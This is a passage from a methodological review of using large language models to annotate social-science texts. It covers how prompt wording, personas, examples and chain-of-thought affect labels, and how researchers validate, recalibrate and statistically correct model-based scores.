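The chain-of-thought prompt made GPT OSS's responses much longer but those of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 much shorter. These two models had written far more than the others under the standard prompt. For them, the comparison is between two amounts of reasoning, and the chain-of-thought prompt may have produced less.

The output format may also have limited the reasoning. Every prompt asked for structured output with one field, "response", and none for a rationale, so a model that followed the format strictly could not write any visible reasoning before its label.

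If chain-of-thought mainly adds reasoning that a model would otherwise skip, it should help ordinary models more than reasoning models. Kappa rose by an average of 0.02 for the three ordinary models and by almost nothing for the three reasoning models, which weakly supports this explanation. But Gemma 3, an ordinary model, did slightly worse, and differences this small need repeated runs to confirm.

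### Expert personas

A persona prompt gives the model a role, such as an experienced coder. It adds no information about the construct, so there is little reason to expect it to correct a misreading of the codebook. It could affect the style of the answer or make the model apply a specialist meaning to an ambiguous term. McLaren and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. Zheng and colleagues found that the effects of different personas were largely random, while Hu and Collier found modest gains where annotators disagreed often but by small amounts.

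Every model in McLaren's study except Llama 3.1 had an average F1 0.01 to 0.02 higher with the persona. Llama's average F1 fell by 0.10, but its kappa fell by only 0.02. On economic sentiment, its F1 fell from 0.474 to 0.363 while its kappa rose, so stray answers probably explain that part of the drop. The decline on psychological distance appears more genuine.

The effect of a persona can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Chiang and Lee put a description of either a helpful, honest and harmless assistant or a human annotator before ChatGPT's rating instructions. Both descriptions significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings when the prompt asked for the score alone, as in the existing scoring method G-Eval, but neither did when the prompt also asked for an explanation or an analysis. These results are from 2023, and some evidence suggests that newer models respond less to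 personas.

### Testing hundreds of combinations

In *Introducing HALC*, Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf (2025) tested every combination of eight prompt components on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Mistral NeMo. The models classified 100 German reader comments by whether they addressed climate change. Three components had three versions each: the role (none, a scientist or a chatbot), the level of justification and the step-by-step phrase. The other five, such as background information, had two versions each, which gives 3³ × 2⁵ = 864 prompts.

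Most of the prompts were about 75% accurate, though some did much worse. The trained coders judged that 31 of the 100 comments addressed climate change, so the typical prompt was only slightly better than answering "no" every time, which would have been 69% accurate.

The reference labels may explain part of this. When the three researchers coded the same comments together, their labels matched the trained coders' labels 76% of the time, with an alpha of only 0.43. A prompt that is 75% accurate agrees with the coders about as often as the researchers did. With labels this uncertain, we can identify very bad prompts but can hardly rank the good ones. Chance makes ranking even harder, since an accuracy of 75% measured on 100 texts has a standard error of about four percentage points.

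Reich and colleagues then repeated 100 of the better prompts 50 times per comment, bringing this first stage to more than two million requests. They used the results to design HALC, a procedure for building and selecting prompts from an existing codebook. They report that it found reliable prompts on two further datasets.

In *What's in a Prompt?*, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested prompts on four social science tasks, varying the prompts' length, the type of output they requested, whether they defined the construct, and whether they asked for an explanation. The prompt affected both accuracy and compliance, meaning whether the model answered in the requested form. Asking for numbers instead of labels lowered both. Minor changes to a prompt could also greatly alter how often each label appeared.

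### A hundred wordings of one prompt

In *GPT as a measurement tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The paper, from OpenAI and Harvard University, introduces GABRIEL, a software package that has OpenAI's models rate texts from 0 to 100 on attributes the researcher describes. To test whether wording matters, they rewrote the standard prompt in 100 styles, including mock-archaic English and text-message slang. One version had 32 words and another 563. The model used each version to rate 300 excerpts from American presidents' State of the Union addresses on ten attributes.

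For seven of the ten attributes, the average correlation with ratings from the standard prompt was at least 0.90. It was highest for focus on foreign policy, at 0.98, and lowest for isolationism, at 0.76. Very short prompts did about as well as long ones.

A second test kept the rest of the prompt the same and changed the definitions of the attributes. For every attribute but one, ratings based on 100 different definitions had an average correlation of at least 0.81 with ratings based on the attribute's name alone. The exception was anger towards the other party, at 0.64. Such anger was rare in the excerpts, which may have made the correlation less stable. Asirvatham and colleagues treat a low correlation as a sign that the definition is ambiguous.

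The ratings did change when the meaning of a definition changed. The researchers had GPT write 3,000 tweets, each about clean energy, plants and landscapes, or animals. Without a definition, the tweets about plants and landscapes had an average pro-environment rating of 50. With a definition that counted only support for clean energy, their average fell to 5. The model therefore did not ignore the instructions, although tweets written to fit a single theme are easier to tell apart than real ones.

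### Why the findings conflict

Part of the conflict comes from the measure. A correlation doesn't change if a new wording raises every rating by ten points, so the GABRIEL test can't detect such a shift. Even a correlation of 0.90 allows for substantial differences. If the ratings from both prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, the differences between them have a standard deviation of

30 × √(2 × (1 − 0.90)) ≈ 13 points

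If a researcher split normally distributed ratings into two equal groups, "high" and "low", about 14% of the texts would change groups when the prompt was reworded. A study that measures agreement between labels would report the same behaviour as noticeable sensitivity to wording.

Some of the remaining variation in results depends on whether a study reworded the prompt or changed its procedure. The GABRIEL variants all asked for the same judgment on the same scale. McLaren and colleagues added examples, which can give the model more information about the codebook, or a request to reason, which can change what it writes before the label. In the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, paraphrasing or shortening the prompt made no significant difference to ChatGPT's story ratings, while new scoring criteria made them slightly worse. The researchers think that the new criteria didn't fully match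 the human raters' standards and that their five levels obscured differences between stories.

But rewording alone can also have large effects. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, half formal and half conversational. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%, and Llama's from 39% to 76%. The formatting was the same throughout, and the temperature was zero, so random sampling can't explain such wide ranges.

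The effect of phrasing probably depends on the task. GPT-4o mini's best and worst prompts both listed six category names, including "entity" and "description", without defining them. A question such as "What is jazz?" could belong to either of these two, so small differences in phrasing may decide which one the model chooses. Populism and religious rhetoric have more familiar meanings, and on a scale from 0 to 100 a rating can shift slightly without changing the answer completely, as switching categories would.

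A prompt's effect also depends on the model, but not simply on whether the model is weak or strong. ChatGPT was robust to paraphrased prompts in 2023, but in *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), equivalent prompts led Gemma 3 to give academic articles scores with substantially different correlations with the reference scores. Gemma 3 did better when the prompt did not say to base the score on the title and abstract, although omitting this makes the instructions less accurate.

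Averaging several models' ratings may reduce the effect of wording. In *SCRIBE* (2026), rewording the question, changing the scale or adding an instruction to reason changed the combined ratings' correlation with human ratings by at most 0.015. Individual texts' scores can still change a lot when several features of the prompt change together. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models how strongly they would support a post, then repeated the question with different wording and a reversed five-point scale. After the researchers converted the reversed scores to the original scale, the two scores for a tweet differed by 1.05 points on average, though the reversed scale may account for much of that difference.

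To separate these causes, a researcher would have to test each of several wordings with each of several procedures, on the same models and texts, and repeat each run. McLaren and colleagues used one wording per technique, so an apparent effect of personas in general could be an effect of the particular persona sentence they used.

### Agreement between equivalent prompts

Liu proposes treating differently worded prompts like different human coders and measuring how often they agree. For N texts, the agreement between prompts i and j is

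agreement = (number of texts with the same label from i and j) / N

A researcher calculates this for every pair of prompts and reports the average and the spread. With 20 prompts there are 190 pairs. The check doesn't require reference labels, so it works on texts that nobody has coded.

If each text has one correct label, at least one of two prompts is wrong whenever they disagree. GPT-4o mini's prompts agreed on about 71% of the questions on average, and the average accuracy of a pair with that level of agreement can be at most 1 − 0.29/2 ≈ 86%. High agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because every wording may lead the model to the same mistake.

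The paraphrases must also keep the original meaning. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) generates them automatically and makes them increasingly different from the original prompt. The annotation is fragile if agreement falls even with close, readable paraphrases. If agreement falls only once the paraphrases become garbled, the instructions probably no longer make sense.

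Liu's second task shows that a stable average can hide errors. Two models rated 1,200 political claims on the six levels of truthfulness used by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Liu scored each answer by its distance from the correct level, with 1 for an exact match and 0 for the opposite end of the scale. GPT-4o mini averaged between 0.755 and 0.770 with every wording, and Llama between 0.692 and 0.721, yet only about 30% of the labels were exactly right. The test had equal numbers of claims at each level, so if the levels are equally spaced, giving every claim the same middle rating would score 0.70, about the same as Llama's average.

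Liu calls this stubborn consistency and suggests that knowledge stored in the model keeps the answers steady. But although the wordings produced similar amounts of error, they often led to different labels for the same claim. Exact agreement between pairs of prompts ranged from 46% to 71%.

A researcher can reduce such disagreement by running several wordings of a prompt and taking the most common label. On the question-sorting task, voting over ten prompts raised agreement between sets of GPT-4o mini prompts from 0.71 to 0.95 and raised accuracy by roughly 9%. The agreement figure may be inflated because all the sets came from the same 20 prompts. Two random sets of ten share five prompts on average, so they would tend to agree anyway.

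Taking a majority vote across prompts helps with texts that each prompt would usually label correctly, but hurts with texts that each would usually get wrong. Suppose five prompts choose between two labels and make independent errors. If each has a 70% chance of being right about a text, the majority is right 84% of the time, but if each has a 30% chance, the majority is right only 16% of the time. Voting makes the labels more consistent in both cases. Real prompts run on the same model share many of their errors, so the gain on easier texts is usually smaller than this calculation suggests.

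## Choosing a prompt and correcting the errors that remain

A prompt's effect depends on the model and the texts, so researchers have to test candidate prompts on labelled texts from their own data. They can also use these texts to work out how to adjust the scores, and any averages or comparisons based on them, for the errors that remain with the best prompt.

### A fair comparison

For a fair test, the researcher divides the labelled texts at random into three sets. She takes examples for the prompt from the training set, compares prompts on the validation set, and runs the best one once on the test set to measure its accuracy. With 1,000 labelled texts, the sets might contain 100, 500 and 400. If the final prompt is 85% accurate on the 400 test texts, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points.

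McLaren and colleagues recommend this split to anyone who revises a prompt or codebook during the project. They suggest two sets are enough if the model gets the human coders' codebook unchanged. But choosing the best of several models on the same texts also inflates the winner's measured accuracy, so a separate test set is still worthwhile.

They also recommend an order for the decisions. The researcher first shortlists two or three model families that fit the budget and hardware. Parameter count is a poor guide to resource use, since Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters used fewer resources in their tests than DeepSeek R1 with 1.5 billion. Next, the researcher runs each model with a plain zero-shot prompt and keeps the best. Model choice comes early because it made the largest difference, more than 0.15 in average F1, although invalid answers probably exaggerate that figure. Labelled examples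 come next because their effect depends on the model, and personas or requests to reason come last because their effects were erratic. If the results are already good enough, the researcher can stop before either step. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) also recommends validating models on the researcher's own task instead of relying on a ranking.

This order requires fewer tests. Three models, two example settings and three prompt styles make 18 combinations, while testing one choice at a time takes about six runs. But it can miss a good combination. If model A is 80% accurate with or without examples, and model B is 78% accurate without them but 85% with them, the researcher will discard model B too early. Keeping the two best models until after testing examples reduces this risk.

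### Refining the codebook

Improving the codebook may help more than changing the prompt around it. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, tested codebook improvements on six tasks from business research, such as sorting customer-service messages by intent. Research assistants labelled texts independently, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the codebooks until they agreed well enough on new texts. GPT-4o's Cohen's kappa was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with the refined codebooks than with codebooks that had not been through this process. The gains were largest on two customer-service tasks, where kappa had been below 0.1.

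The comparison favours the refined guidelines because the assistants who wrote them also used them to make the reference labels. The original guidelines may describe a slightly different construct, in which case a model that followed them faithfully would agree less with those labels. The gain therefore shows that GPT-4o followed the new definitions, but not that they are better.

Changes to the rest of the prompt mattered less. Cheng and colleagues had models classify business proposals using a plain prompt, a persona or a request to reason, each with the guidelines in either the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, or the user's message. Across the six versions, GPT-4o's kappa stayed between 0.58 and 0.61, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. Each model did best with the guidelines in the system prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant.

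The study also shows how poor reference labels can mislead. On message intent, the assistants who developed the guidelines agreed with each other with a mean kappa of 0.61. Three other assistants, who had only read the finished guidelines, reached 0.23. Yet every model agreed more with this second group than with the first, by 0.16 to 0.23. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models and the second group made the same mistakes because neither knew the unwritten rules that had emerged in the first group's discussions. A researcher who used the second group's labels as the reference would have overestimated the models' accuracy.

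### How many texts a comparison needs

Cheng and colleagues consider 100 to 200 labelled documents enough for most evaluations, while McLaren and colleagues suggest a few hundred. Samples of this size can reveal large differences between models, but not small differences between prompts.

Two prompts should always run on the same texts. Only the texts on which exactly one of them is correct then help to tell them apart. Let d be the share of such texts and g the gain in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

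n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

texts. Suppose the new prompt alone is correct on 6% of texts and the old prompt alone on 4%. Then d is 0.10 and g is 0.02, so n = 7.84 × 0.0996 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,950. Testing each prompt on different texts would take far more, about 6,000 per prompt if their accuracies are 80% and 82%.

| Gain in accuracy | Texts where exactly one prompt is correct | Texts needed |
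|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10% | 1,950 |
| 2 points | 20% | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 10% | 310 |
| 5 points | 20% | 620 |
| 10 points | 20% | 150 |

Many published comparisons are too small to detect a gain of two points. For example, Dunivin tested rationales on 111 passages, and Reich and colleagues compared 864 prompts on 100 comments. With 200 texts and d at 0.10, a study would detect a true two-point gain only about one time in seven. An observed gain would have to be at least 4.4 points to be significant, so any study that detected the true gain would also exaggerate it. A researcher who can't tell two prompts apart with the texts available can use the cheaper one.

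### How trying many prompts can produce a finding

Trying many prompts is most dangerous when a researcher chooses among them after seeing what each does to the study's conclusion.

Suppose a researcher compares 2,000 posts by men with 2,000 by women, and 30% of the posts in each group are negative. With one prompt, the model correctly labels 80% of the negative posts in both groups, but it also labels 10% of the men's other posts and 16% of the women's as negative. The researcher therefore measures 31% negative posts for men and 35% for women. This false difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.005), although the labels are about 85% accurate. Another wording might produce equal error rates in both groups and show no difference, so a researcher who tries several wordings can pick the one that gives the result they want.

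In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this could happen. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models from 2024 and 2025 label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran a logistic regression on the human labels and repeated it with the labels from every combination of model and prompt. The table shows how often the conclusions differed.

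| Wrong conclusion | At least one combination produced it | Average rate for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A difference where the human labels show none | 94.4% | 26.3% |
| No difference where the human labels show one | 98.1% | 31.7% |
| A significant difference in the wrong direction | 68.3% | 4.3% |

The middle column covers at least 90 combinations per task, so even a method with the usual 5% false positive rate would often produce at least one false positive. The average rates are therefore more informative about the models. Baumann and colleagues combine the three errors into an overall risk that gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. This risk was 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the smallest Llama model, compared with 53% for random labels. Even accurate labels could carry a high risk, as in one task where some labels with a weighted F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong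 conclusion half the time.

These rates partly reflect the sharp cut-off at p = 0.05. If the human labels give p = 0.06 and the model's labels give p = 0.04, this counts as a false positive, although the two estimates may be almost identical. Near the cut-off, the rate of false positives approached 70%. But errors remained common further from it, and Baumann and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty in the human results hardly changed their estimates.

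In Baumann and colleagues' analysis, using examples instead of a zero-shot prompt, or detailed instead of brief instructions, accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the statistical model could explain. Wording can still matter. The analysis measured average effects and controlled for F1, so it counts any benefit from a more accurate prompt as an effect of F1. A change of wording can also reverse a particular conclusion without changing the average. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the models and prompts before the analysis and reporting the results from every combination tried.

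### Testing whether a model can replace a human annotator

A researcher who has chosen a prompt still has to decide whether its labels are good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing the model with individual annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 texts. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and counts how often the model matches the remaining people at least as well as the person left out does. The researcher also counts how often that person matches them at least as well as the model does, so a tie counts for both.

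The model doesn't have to do better than the person, because it is much cheaper. It gets an allowance of 0.20 against experts, 0.15 against trained annotators and 0.10 against crowd workers. Suppose that, out of 100 texts, the model matches the other annotators better on 15, the person matches them better on 20, and the two tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 0.80 and the person's is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.20, the model wins this comparison (p < 0.01), but with an allowance of 0.10 it doesn't. The model passes the test if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for multiple tests. Passing therefore means that the model is not worse than a typical annotator by more than the allowance.

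Calderon and colleagues tried four prompting techniques: zero-shot, four labelled examples, chain-of-thought, and an ensemble that took the majority label over several models and prompts. The next table shows how often each model did at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator on two of the five datasets in this comparison. The models rated news summaries from 1 to 5 in one dataset and judged the emotional support in replies to queer teenagers in the other.

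| Model | Summaries: zero-shot | Four examples | Chain-of-thought | Support: zero-shot | Four examples | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Across the five datasets and four models, examples raised this share in 13 of 20 cases and lowered it in 5. Chain-of-thought prompting raised it in 11 and lowered it in 8. The ensembles did no better overall than examples alone. On the summaries, no model passed without examples, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini usually passed with them.

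Calderon and colleagues think that the examples helped on the summaries by bringing the models' scores closer to the human distribution. The results without examples support this. GPT-4o's summary ratings correlated at 0.54 with the human ratings and Mistral-7B's at only 0.12, yet Mistral did at least as well as an annotator 62% of the time and GPT-4o only 48%. For scores on a scale, the test result depends on how close the model's scores are to the human ones, so a model that ranks texts well can fail because its scores are too low.

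All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. *AltRA-Test* extends the method to data in which different people labelled different texts, and reports that models passed in about half of the setups. Baumann and colleagues found that passing doesn't make later analysis safe. A model can be as accurate as a typical annotator and still make mistakes more often in one group than in another.

### Recalibrating the scores

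Some errors don't require a better prompt. In recalibration, a researcher fits a curve that converts the model's scores into reference scores on a labelled sample, and then applies it to all the texts. The simplest curve is a straight line, a + b × score. If the model's scores are one point too low throughout, as GPT-4.1's were on average for the baseball fans, the best line has b = 1 and a = 1:

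| Text | Model's score | Reference score | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The average error falls from −1 to 0, but texts 2 and 3 are still in the wrong order. A curve that always rises keeps texts in the order of their original scores, and it can't separate ties. A prompt that improves the ranking can therefore be more useful than one that only shifts the scores up, since recalibration can make that shift with very little effort. For example, if the errors have an average of −1 and an RMSE of 1.5, removing the average leaves an RMSE of √(1.5² − 1²) ≈ 1.12. With 200 labelled texts, the standard error of the estimated shift is only 1.12/√200 ≈ 0.08 points.

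Recalibration can turn labels into probabilities. Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label tweets as ironic or not. Treating each label as certain gives a mean squared error of 0.259 on the test tweets, slightly worse than the 0.25 from giving every tweet a 50% chance of irony. A logistic regression on 3,834 labelled tweets converted "Ironic" into a probability of 0.69 and "Not" into 0.19. If those probabilities also hold for new tweets, the expected squared error is 0.22 for tweets labelled "Ironic" and 0.15 for those labelled "Not". This recalibration doesn't change how the tweets rank, but adding other information about them to the regression could.

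Correcting every score with a single curve can leave errors that differ between groups. Suppose a model scores women's answers 1.5 points too low and men's 0.5 points too low. If the groups are the same size, adding one point to every score corrects the overall average. But women's scores are still half a point too low and men's are now half a point too high, so the difference between the groups is still off by one point.

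### Correcting later estimates

In most studies, the scores are only a step towards an average, a comparison or a regression. A random labelled sample can correct such results directly, even if the individual scores stay wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. For an average, *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula as

corrected average = average model score on the unlabelled texts + average of (human score − model score) on the labelled texts

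Suppose a researcher has 10,400 survey answers about money worries, and people score a random 400 of them. The model's average is 5.2 on the other 10,000 answers. On the 400, the human average is 6.3 and the model's is 5.4, so the model scores 0.9 too low on average. The corrected average is 5.2 + 0.9 = 6.1.

The standard error combines the uncertainty from both groups of texts. If the model's scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 and its errors one of 1.5, it is

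√(2.2² / 10,000 + 1.5² / 400) ≈ 0.078

The human scores alone, with a standard deviation of 2.5, would have a standard error of 2.5/√400 = 0.125.

| Method | Average worry | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's scores alone | 5.2 | ±0.04 |
| Human scores alone | 6.3 | ±0.25 |
| Corrected | 6.1 | ±0.15 |

The model's scores alone give the narrowest interval, but their bias shifts it away from the true value. Correcting them with the human-labelled sample removes this bias and gives a more precise result than the human scores alone.

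A prompt that makes the errors vary less narrows the interval further. If it reduces the standard deviation of the errors from 1.5 to 1.0, the margin falls to ±0.11. The researcher could instead keep the margin at ±0.15 and label only about 180 answers rather than 400. A prompt that only raises every score by 0.9 would not narrow the interval, because the errors would vary as much as before. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's full probabilities instead of its most likely label can also affect the precision of a corrected regression.

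Inaccurate model scores can make the estimate less precise. If their errors had a standard deviation of 3, the margin would be ±0.30, wider than with the human scores alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting the weight given to the model's scores. In the example, the estimate becomes 6.3 + λ × (5.2 − 5.4), where λ = 1 gives the original method and λ = 0 leaves out the model's scores.

Design-based supervised learning extends the correction to comparisons and regressions. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each text's score with

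corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (human score − prediction)

R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text entered the labelled sample. The prediction comes from a second model, fitted to the labelled texts, that estimates the human score from the language model's output and other information. In the survey example, π is 400/10,400, or 1/26. If the prediction for a labelled answer is 5 and the human score is 6, the corrected value is 5 + 26 × (6 − 5) = 31. This is not a sensible score for one answer, but each labelled text represents 26 texts, so the errors in the predictions cancel out on average. Regressing the corrected values on gender would also correct the comparison between men and women.

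In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their correction restored the rate to 95%. It works however biased the labels are, provided that each text has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen for hand labeling. Researchers can therefore sample more heavily from a rare category, but they can't just label whichever texts are convenient. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), a prediction-powered correction applied to human samples with a skewed composition had larger errors than the human data alone at every sample size tested.

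A held-out test set can serve as this labelled sample if the researcher drew it at random from the texts in the study. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests labelling 5–10% of the texts, but precision depends mainly on the number of labelled texts, and 5% is 50 texts in a collection of 1,000 but 5,000 in a collection of 100,000. Fang and colleagues list software for these corrections, including the dsl package in R and ppi_py in Python.

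Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections greatly reduced false positives but missed up to 60 percentage points more real differences than an uncorrected mix of human and model labels. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the uncorrected mix finds more differences of every kind, and it found false ones in 30–38% of cases where there were none. More surprisingly, 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. The guarantee in *PPI++* that intervals will be at least as good as those from the labelled data alone assumes large samples. Baumann and colleagues' datasets had at most 10,000 texts and often far fewer, so after 1,000 human labels there was sometimes little text left for a model to label.

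In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) show with three datasets that the choice of measurement method can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. Correcting with human labels restored valid results but widened the intervals, and combining several open models recovered much of the lost precision.
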